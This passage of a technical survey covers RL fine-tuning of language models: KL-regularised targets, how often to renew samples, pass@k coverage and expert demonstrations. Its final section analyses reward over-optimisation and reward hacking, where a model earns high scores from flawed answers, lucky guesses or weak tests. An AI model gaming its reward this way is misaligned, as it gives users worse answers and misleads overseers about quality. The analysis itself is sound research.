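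The effect is strongest with graded rewards. Suppose a reward model scores two equally likely answers 0.90 and 0.88, a difference that may well be noise. One round at β = 0.1 makes the higher-scored answer 1.2 times as likely as the other. After ten rounds it is 7.4 times as likely, and after fifty about 22,000 times. With a pass/fail reward, the limit of repeated rounds is milder because correct answers keep their original odds relative to each other.

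The simplest remedy is to choose the number of rounds n in advance and use nβ in each, so that the last round reaches the original target. Another is to keep πref in the loss. For weighted SFT on samples from the current policy πk, the weight becomes proportional to

exp(r/β) × πref(y)/πk(y)

Once πk equals π*, these weights are the same for every answer, and further training has no effect on average. For regression, Kim and colleagues make the equivalent correction by subtracting β log(πk/πref) from the reward. The correction is harder to use as a weight because the ratio can become very large or very small for a long answer.

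### A theorem on improving coverage

Kim and colleagues also prove how much renewal can save when the labels are noisy comparisons. In each round, the learner samples pairs of answers from its current policy, and an annotator picks the winner of each pair with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. DPO then fits the next policy, always using the original reference policy.

The policies have the form πref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), rescaled to sum to 1, where φ(y) lists d known features of an answer y and θ lists d adjustable numbers. Some θ* gives π* exactly, and the learner starts at most a distance R from it. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under π* with how much they vary among the sampled answers. C(r) is the worst coverage when the samples come from a policy whose θ is within distance r of θ*, and it never exceeds exp(2r).

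A learner closer to the target therefore collects more informative pairs. With n pairs, one round reduces the distance from r to a new value r′ given roughly by

r′² = c × C(r)/n

where c gathers the constants. Take R = 3 and the worst case C(r) = exp(2r), and choose n so that the first round halves the distance. Over four rounds the distance falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.08. By the same formula, a learner that drew all 4n pairs from the reference policy would end at 0.75.

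The general result is similar. To get within ε of θ*, any method restricted to reference samples needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs on the hardest problems, while renewed sampling needs only about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε), spread over roughly log(R/ε) rounds. These rates omit further logarithmic factors and assume that β is about 1/R, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards. Both approaches need about C(R) pairs before they learn anything, so renewing the samples doesn't remove the difficulty of getting a first success. If coverage improves quickly, the theorem also suggests using large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between.

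The advantage of renewal in this setting depends on noise in the labels. If the learner can query exact rewards, regression on one batch that covers all the features recovers θ*, so renewal is unnecessary. For more general policies, Kim and colleagues prove that with renewal and exact scores, the error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a floor set by the reward model's own error. The theorem also assumes that the true annotator labels each new pair, whereas in practice a reward model usually does.

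They also describe a compromise that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that covers every direction in feature space. For text, computing that distribution would mean optimising over all possible answers to every prompt, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model labelled the pairs of summaries. The model kept improving over five rounds of DPO with new summaries, but when it trained for five epochs on the first round's summaries, its performance levelled off early and then declined. The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scores 32.0% before this training.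 Preference distillation trains on a reward model's predicted probabilities instead of sampled labels.

| Method | Without renewal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original reference | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation, original reference | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL, moving reference | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
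| REBEL with corrected rewards | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The runs without renewal lasted three epochs for DPO and preference distillation and five for REBEL. REBEL's decline after the third round fits the prediction about a moving reference, but it is less than one point, within the usual standard error on this benchmark. The REBEL run also changed β between rounds, and the corrected version restored only part of the pull towards the original model. The gains from renewal are better supported, at 4.2 points for DPO and 7.5 for preference distillation.

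### Semi-online preference training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares different intervals between renewals. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, and calls schedules between offline and fully online "semi-online". The table's first three results columns show accuracy after training on mathematics. The last shows AlpacaEval win rates, judged by GPT-4o, after separate training on chat prompts.

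| When the generator gets new weights | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 32.0% |
| Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | – | 58.5% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 62.8% |
| Every update, with GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 59.1% |

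In mathematics, renewing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as renewing them at every step, and the differences between the renewed versions were mostly within the standard errors. On chat prompts, training with the same interval was too unstable with the settings used. The chat set had only 1,000 prompts and each update used 32, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the set.

The mathematics comparison changes the reference model as well as the samples. The renewed DPO runs updated the reference along with the generator, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference, with β = 0.1. Part of the offline run's five-point deficit on Math500 may therefore come from being held closer to the starting model. Keeping the reference fixed in online DPO was difficult, however, because those runs were more likely to collapse into very short answers. In the chat runs,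 the reference stayed fixed throughout, and renewing the samples still gained more than 20 points.

### Two rounds of generation for a coding model

OAPL, the squared-error method of Ritter and colleagues, is designed for long intervals between renewals. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics with new samples every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with importance weights, trained on samples at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems, both with one attempt per problem and with several. Another run, with new samples every 100 updates, also learned steadily.

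For the coding experiment, Ritter and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to generate eight answers to every prompt in the training set of DeepCoder. DeepCoder is a public model trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. They dropped every prompt without a correct answer and trained for one epoch, or 418 updates. The resulting model then answered 4,000 randomly chosen prompts, and they trained it on those answers for four more epochs. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder.

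It did so with about 200,000 generated answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Some of DeepCoder's answers had a shorter length limit, and counting each of those as half an answer reduces its total to about 580,000.

The comparison favours OAPL in some respects. Ritter and colleagues tested the four checkpoints from the second round and reported the best one, and in mathematics they averaged each run's highest accuracy. They tried four combinations of penalty strengths for OAPL in mathematics and describe no similar search for GRPO. DeepCoder's developers had reported 60.6%, but Ritter and colleagues measured a lower score, and others also failed to reproduce the figure. Filtering out the problems the model always failed is less of an objection, since GRPO also learns nothing from a group of failures, but it meant the first round could not directly teach the model anything about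 those problems.

Neither OAPL nor the GRPO baseline penalised distance from a fixed reference, so these runs don't show how well renewal solves the original KL-regularised problem. Even the penalty for moving away from the lagged policy was weak. OAPL's loss uses one β to estimate V*, set to 1, and another to penalise the log-ratio, set to 0.001, the same very small value as in the Advantage Matching runs. Because the two values differ, π* is no longer the loss's exact optimum. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from samples 400 updates old, but much weaker evidence that it learns the target policy.

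### Where old samples destabilise GRPO

Standard GRPO tolerates much less lag. *BAPO* (2025) found that as samples get older, GRPO clips more tokens, becomes less stable and loses variety in its outputs faster. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), increasing the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered the final accuracy of GRPO and two of its variants on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Collapse isn't simply due to chance, since *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports runs with different random seeds that all collapsed at the same batch, after almost identical learning curves.

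*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* examines which updates are harmful when training on old samples, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1,024 updates per batch. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing, so accuracy levelled off early. When the range was widened to between 0 and 5, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. The old samples evidently still contained useful information, but some of the updates were harmful.

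Before each collapse, tokens from wrong answers became far less likely than under the sampling policy. The paper marks the first token in a wrong answer whose ratio πθ/πold falls below a threshold such as 1/10,000. Masking only such tokens did not prevent collapse, but masking the other tokens after the first one did.

This happens because GRPO weights each token by that token's own probability ratio. Suppose the 50th token of a wrong answer is now 100,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it, while the 51st, given the first 50, is about as likely as before. The current model would almost never reach the 51st token, so a proper correction would give it almost no weight. But its own ratio is close to 1, so GRPO lowers its probability at nearly full strength. The same happens to hundreds of later tokens, and these updates change parameters that the model also uses for its normal answers.

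The resulting method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range but skips any wrong answer that contains such a token. The next table shows its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 4,096 updates, for different numbers of generation rounds.

| Method | Generation rounds | Updates per round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,024 | 4 | 47.3% |
| GRPO | 4 | 1,024 | 41.8% |
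| μ-GRPO | 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| μ-GRPO | 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| μ-GRPO | 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| μ-GRPO | 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

The last row is fully offline training, which comes within 1.6 points of standard GRPO. Its dataset is not small, because all these runs process the same number of prompt groups. Using fewer rounds reduces switching between generation and training but doesn't reduce the number of samples. In a separate test on one fixed set of answers, smaller batches with more updates did better than larger, fresher batches (44.2% with 1,259 updates against 41.9% with 157).

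With four rounds, μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two thirds as long on average. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, where it scored 48.2% against standard GRPO's 50.3% but finished in 25.9 hours instead of 58.2. On a coding task, it scored 38.6% against 39.3% in less than half the time. Every score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, with one checkpoint every 200 updates. Selecting the best checkpoint can hide a decline late in training, which is the failure these methods are meant to prevent.

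*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes the same pattern of early success and later failure. Its method, M2PO, limits the average squared log-ratio over a batch by masking the tokens that push it above the limit, which removes far fewer tokens than ordinary clipping. The paper reports that training on samples at least 256 updates old was stable and matched on-policy training for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

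Later comparisons disagree about how much lag M2PO tolerates. In the μ-GRPO experiments, with 1,024 updates per round, M2PO's best checkpoints stayed within 1.4 points of standard GRPO on all five models and beat GRPO on one. But in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), with a lag of only 32, M2PO's accuracy on Math500 peaked and then declined. A lag that M2PO tolerates in one set-up is evidently not a safe limit for another.

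### How much renewal was enough

Mu and colleagues tested renewing the samples once in weighted SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with DRIFT for 100 updates, sampled new exchanges from that checkpoint, and trained for another 100. The resulting model averaged 61.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 60.5% after 200 updates on one batch. If the second stage used the ordinary weights, it also sharpened the target from β = 0.1 to β = 0.05. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because lowering β in a single stage had not helped. The 0.7-point difference could also be due to chance.

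The table gives the sparsest schedule in each experiment that kept up with its online baseline.

| Experiment | Sparsest schedule that kept up | With less renewal |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, mathematics | Every 100 updates | One batch fell clearly short |
| The same paper, chat | Every 10 updates | Unstable at 100 |
| Ritter and colleagues, mathematics | Every 50 updates | Still stable at 100 |
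| Ritter and colleagues, coding | Two rounds in total | No result for one round |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | Four rounds in total | One round was 1.6 points below GRPO |
| *Prosperity before Collapse* | A lag of at least 256 updates | Disputed by later tests |
| Mu and colleagues | One batch | – |

None of these experiments needed new samples at every update. This agrees with the shuffling test by Tang and colleagues, where the answers only had to be roughly current. A few rounds of sampling aren't always enough, though. In Chaudhry's counting task, three rounds of rejection sampling closed only about 30% of the gap to GRPO, and Kim and colleagues' DPO runs were still improving in the third round.

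The number of updates is also a poor unit for comparing schedules. Old samples become less useful as the model moves away from the policy that generated them, and a hundred small updates on new prompts may move it less than ten large ones on repeated prompts. Trainers could instead track the KL divergence from the sampling policy, or the success rate on a few fresh answers, and renew the samples when either has changed substantially.

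## Solutions the reference model rarely or never produces

Drawing new samples can't help until the model produces a right answer to learn from. When a stored batch contains no right answer to a prompt, the reference policy may give right answers zero probability or a tiny one, or it may give them a reasonable probability and the batch missed them by chance.

### How far the target can move

The target policy only reweights the reference policy's answers, so it never produces an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy. Online training has no advantage here, because a policy that optimised the objective perfectly would never produce such an answer either.

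Other answers can become more likely, but only up to a limit. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of

exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

which is the earlier ceiling of about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1. This ceiling held the one-in-a-million prompt to a success rate of 2%. For that prompt to reach 50%, β would have to fall to about 0.072.

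| Reference probability of a right answer | Target policy at β = 0.1 | One stored batch | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Never contains one | No advantage under the ideal objective |
| Tiny | At most 22,000 times higher | Almost certainly lacks one | May find one after learning from other prompts |
| Moderate, but missed by chance | Often close to 1 | Lacks one | Likely to find one in later samples |

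A language model gives every token some probability, so an answer has zero chance of being sampled mainly because the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Precomputed samples collected with such a cut-off never include answers that need the excluded tokens. Online training with the same cut-off can still produce those answers if it makes the tokens likely enough to be kept.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes an online run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works, but the player should switch to another tool after repeated failures. They controlled how often the games included this switch, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups in which at least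 one attempt would switch and win, as estimated from the model before RL. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made it even rarer. With four or eight times the training budget, however, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it, so the original runs at that level had made too few attempts for so rare a switch.

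In one of these runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from the other rules to switch in general. Weighted SFT could generalise in the same way from stored successes, but it couldn't then sample the answers that had become likely. All the experiments were online, so they don't show whether a stored batch with 35 successful groups would be enough.

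### Does online training find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards teaches language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. If online training finds only solutions that the reference model already produces occasionally, a large enough set of precomputed samples would contain them too.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a correct one. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time scores 0.01 on it at k = 1 and 0.92 at k = 256.

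*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. The RL models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

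Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The starting model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, although this test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes some existing solutions more likely and causes the model to lose others.

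Optimising the KL-regularised objective exactly would not cause this loss. With a pass/fail reward, the target policy multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by exp(1/β), so it never lowers a prompt's success rate or its pass@k for any k. Any narrowing must come from how training approximates or departs from that target. Yue and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and gave a much lower pass@128. At that value, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to exp(1,000), which is no limit in practice, so these runs are weak evidence about training at β = 0.1.

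### Retests with more samples and longer limits

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) retested nine public RL models, including four used by Yue and colleagues. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. In a joint test at the usual limits on answer length, only one model narrowly showed a crossing, and that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

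The length limit alone could change the result. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of answers from DeepScaleR-1.5B's starting model and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the two models' curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, far fewer answers were cut off and the curves crossed. Chen Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data. The table shows each RL model's lead over its starting model.

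| RL model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL comes from a study of prolonged RL training that is often cited against Yue and colleagues. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the study found lasting gains in the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. The small loss in competition mathematics is compatible with this, and longer training seems to widen coverage on some tasks and narrow it slightly on others.

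A few prompts account for the losses. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts on each of 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once, and each solved about a dozen that it had not. On each of two AIME problems, the starting model had succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one and none on the other. At β = 0.1, the exact KL-regularised optimum would have raised both success rates equally, to over 99.9%. On the lost problems, the RL models mostly repeated a single wrong answer.

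*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar losses and gains. After GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could solve before, but it newly solved 5.4%. The net change in pass@k therefore understates how much training changes which problems the model can solve.

### Evidence that coverage can grow

OAPL, the squared-error method with rare renewals, raised pass@k on competition mathematics at every k from 1 to 256. On the November 2025 HMMT contest, one of the benchmarks, its lead over the starting model grew with k. Ritter and colleagues also found that OAPL's answers stayed varied while GRPO's became more uniform. They attribute this to the infrequent renewals and the penalty for moving away from the lagged policy. If they are right, older samples can help preserve coverage.

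This is good evidence that narrowing isn't universal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stale samples, because GRPO also improved on the starting model over a wide range of k. The contests are small, and Ritter and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its pass@1 on the same benchmarks. The starting model writes long chains of thought, so part of the gain could come from finishing within the length limit. They sampled only 20 answers per programming problem, too few to test the larger k at which Yue and colleagues usually saw the curves cross.

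*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models, all trained from models that already reasoned at length, and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the starting model had finished eight attempts and failed them all. The third part, net of the reverse case, never exceeded 2.1 points on four physics and mathematics sets. Eight failed attempts are only weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, yet the RL models rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed eight times.

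Results also depend on the starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a model part-way through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while SFT followed by RL mainly sharpened the existing distribution. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers one possible way to reconcile the findings, reporting that RL favours easy problems because the model relies on features it already has, but that learning from hard problems can extend what the model can solve. In heavily trained subjects, forgetting on easier problems can hide this gain.

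### What pass@k cannot show

No finite number of failures can show that the reference model's probability of solving a problem is zero rather than small. After 256 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1.2%, and after 4,096 failures it is about 0.07%.

When k is large, a model is also more likely to succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck. In mathematics, reading the solutions helps identify lucky guesses, but researchers rarely read more than a small sample.

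A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new either. On the one-in-a-million prompt, pass@256 is about 0.03% for the reference policy and 99.6% for the target policy at β = 0.1. The target policy only reweights answers that the reference policy could already give, but the increase would look like a new ability on a graph.

High coverage does not guarantee that offline training will succeed, either. In Chaudhry's counting task, GRPO clearly beat training on stored successes even though the untrained model could solve nearly every test problem.

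### Adding answers from experts or stronger models

A trainer can also obtain rare solutions from people or a stronger model. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that this can take very few examples. Qu taught three small models two operations on digit strings. Each model performed either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After GRPO, two of the models still solved none. The third improved, and a later check showed that it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training prompts before RL.

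Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had stayed at zero, solved 6.4% of the test problems at the first attempt after supervised training on 100 worked combinations. GRPO then raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, GRPO raised the score from 75.1% to 98.8%. The tasks were artificial, but they distinguish being able to do the steps from being able to produce a complete solution.

More realistic comparisons gave similar results. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its starting model at every k they tested. Chen Yang compared GRPO with SFT on 1,405 reference solutions, in controlled runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GRPO improved more at k = 1, but all four GRPO models fell slightly behind the starting model at around k = 200. SFT stayed ahead of the starting model up to k = 4,096, where it solved 24 more of 3,000 problems.

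However, adding expert answers changes the target of weighted SFT. If the stored answers come from a mixture m of the reference policy and an expert, m replaces πref in the target, which amounts to changing the reference policy. Multiplying each weight by πref(y)/m(y), as with renewed samples, would restore the original target. But it would also nearly remove any answer the reference policy would almost never write, defeating the purpose of adding it.

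For the one-in-a-million prompt, suppose that one stored answer in eight is a correct expert solution. At β = 0.1, the target is right 99.97% of the time with uncorrected weights, but only 2% of the time with corrected weights. Under the original objective, a model that is always right scores lower than the untrained model, because it earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of at least 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or 1.38. Adding expert answers to such a prompt therefore means deciding that the original penalty was too strict.

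### CHORD: expert answers alongside online training

Training on expert answers can also disrupt a model whose own style is very different. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's solutions. Accuracy first fell, then rose above its starting level as the model adapted, and finally declined as it overfitted.

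Their method, CHORD, trains on expert answers and fresh samples together, with the loss

(1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_SFT

One version lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so training moves gradually from imitation to RL. The other keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001 or p = 0.999.

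The token weight makes it hard for the model to learn a step that it gives a probability near zero. But the model can still learn whole solutions that it would almost never produce. If a solution contains 50 tokens that the model gives a 50% chance each, their joint probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, yet each token gets the maximum weight.

The table shows accuracy on three mathematics contests. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 expert solutions and 20,000 RL problems. They chose the SFT checkpoint by its test score, which favours the two methods that use that checkpoint.

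| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| GRPO | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| Best SFT checkpoint | 55.9% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then GRPO | 58.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% |

The expert answers clearly taught the model something that GRPO alone did not, especially on AIME 2025. However, these scores do not measure coverage at large k. CHORD also still needs online sampling throughout, and it has no KL penalty, so its target isn't π*.

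Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried importance weights, which are the model's probability for each expert token divided by the expert's probability for it. The expert's probabilities are often unknown, so they followed common practice and set them to 1. The weight is then just the model's probability, which favours tokens that are already likely under the model. In their runs, this made the model's output much less varied.

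### Starting from partial solutions

A trainer can instead supply the beginning of a known solution and let the model finish it. The derivation still holds, because a prompt with a partial solution is a longer prompt. The reference policy generates the rest, so the weights exp(r/β)/Z remain correct as long as each starting point has its own Z.

The reference policy completes the earlier 131-step chain about once in a million attempts, but it succeeds about 1% of the time when given the first 87 steps. Once training has made the model reliable from there, the trainer can supply only the first 43 steps, and later none. The success rate again starts near 1% at each stage. Each stage needs new samples from the trained model, because the original policy would still fail on the later steps. If training stops after the first stage, the model has learned only the steps after the 87th.

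The evidence for training with hints or partial solutions is mixed. Shan Yang's comparison included two models trained with hints, QuestA and KnowRL. They newly solved only slightly more problems than the other models, with a net gain of at most 1.8 points. Chen Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to problems it had stopped solving. ProRL never succeeded with up to 128 tokens of help, and it succeeded in only 17.2% of attempts with 4,096. That test involved no further training and used problems on which RL had already entrenched a wrong answer, so partial solutions may work better before that happens. Qu proposes measuring a model's success rate with different numbers of solution steps supplied, which would show in advance where the model needs help.

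### PEAR: supervised training that prepares for RL

The best supervised checkpoint may not be the best starting point for online training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with many supervised losses, then gave them all the same RL training. The rankings changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that scored best before RL scored worst after it.

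The PEAR paper attributes the problem to stored answers that continue in ways the model itself would not. PEAR weights each token by how likely the current model, πθ, is to produce the rest of the stored answer, relative to the policy that wrote it, πβ. The weight is the product of the ratios πθ/πβ over all later tokens, with optional discounting and limits on extreme values. If πβ would continue as stored 72% of the time and the current model only 2%, the token gets a weight of about 0.03.

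PEAR's weight for a token leaves out that token's own probability. An unlikely step therefore keeps its full influence if the model could plausibly have written what follows, whereas CHORD would give that step little weight. This may help the model learn a missing idea from PEAR without also learning an unfamiliar style.

A simpler version gives every token the ratio for the whole answer. If the stored data contain only correct answers and the trainer doesn't clip the weights, the average update on each prompt is proportional to the gradient of the model's success rate, counting only answers that πβ can produce. This is an off-policy form of ordinary RL without a KL penalty, so it doesn't target π* either. It also gives almost no weight to answers that the current model would almost never write, so it adds little coverage unless the lower limit on the weights raises theirs.

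Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% accuracy on logic puzzles when trained with PEAR and then RL, compared with 13.1% when ordinary SFT preceded the same RL. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, PEAR raised pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 5% to 35%, or by about nine problems. These are the largest gains that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report. Because both were measured after online RL, they show that PEAR provides a better starting point for RL, but they don't show that it can replace RL.

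## Reward errors and loss of earlier abilities

Most of the comparisons so far measured how well models did on the tasks they were trained on. Those scores don't show whether a model has learned to earn reward without giving better answers, or has lost abilities that the new task doesn't use.

### How a small reward error grows

A model over-optimises when its measured reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which measured reward rises steadily as the policy moves away from the reference, while true reward peaks and then falls.

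Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. About 90% are ordinary and deserve a reward of 0.5, and almost 10% are good and deserve 0.8. One in 10,000 is worthless, but a flaw in the reward gives it a score of 1. The table shows the target policy for different values of β.

| β | Share of flawed answers | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
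| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Online and offline training share this target, so neither avoids the error in principle, but an online run finds the flawed answer more easily. Once the policy gives that answer 1% of the time, about one sample in 100 earns a high score for it, and scoring new samples corrects the model only where the reward is right.

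With eight stored answers to each of 10,000 such prompts, only about eight of the 80,000 answers would be flawed. No answer's weight can exceed eight, so the flawed answers would get at most about 0.08% of the total weight, even at β = 0.02. The cap that makes weighted SFT slow to learn rare right answers also limits what it learns from rare flawed ones. The cap does not protect against common flaws, such as a reward that favours long answers. A few examples might also teach the model a trick that works on many prompts, and renewing the samples would then reinforce it.

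A trainer can also inspect a stored batch before using it, for example by reading the answers with the largest weights or rescoring them with a second checker. In an online run, flawed answers may appear only after thousands of updates, so someone has to keep checking the outputs during training. But inspecting stored answers doesn't show what the trained model will write, because an offline loss can move probability to answers that nobody scored, as in Song and colleagues' example of the third answer.

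Verifiable rewards do not eliminate reward hacking, although the ICLR Blogposts article says they do. A check on the final number rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation, and a test suite can miss bugs. With less thorough tests, some of the nearly correct programs in Venkatkrishna and colleagues' hardest lists could have earned full reward.

Offline training can over-optimise too, as it did in Tang and colleagues' comparisons at equal KL. Those experiments used preference losses, so the result may not carry over to filtering or weighted SFT.

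### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy where the reward is reliable. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that it can't do this alone, and give an example with four possible answers. With 100 human comparisons, the reference policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B and C 0.5% each, and D the remaining 49%. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has a reward of 0. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

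There is a 13% chance that none of the comparisons includes B or C. In that case, the data fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may guess wrong. The table shows the resulting policies at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of the guessed answer | True reward, wrong guess | True reward, right guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
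| KL penalty | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| KL and χ² penalties | 93% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

After a wrong guess, the KL-regularised policy is worse than the reference policy, although the data clearly show that A is a decent answer. A larger β makes the policy less greedy but also moves it back towards D, and no value of β raises its true reward above 0.42. The policy also lowers the probability of both A and D, the only answers in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this to the common observation that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

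The KL penalty is weak because it grows only with the log of π/πref for each answer, so at β = 0.1 the ratio can reach 22,000. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of (π/πref − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. It penalises the ratio itself, which limits it to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11 at the same β.

It also bounds the damage from reward errors. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's answers. The average error under another policy π is the reference average of the error times π/πref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

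ε × √(1 + 2χ²)

where χ² is the divergence of π from πref. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because it can stay small while a few ratios become enormous.

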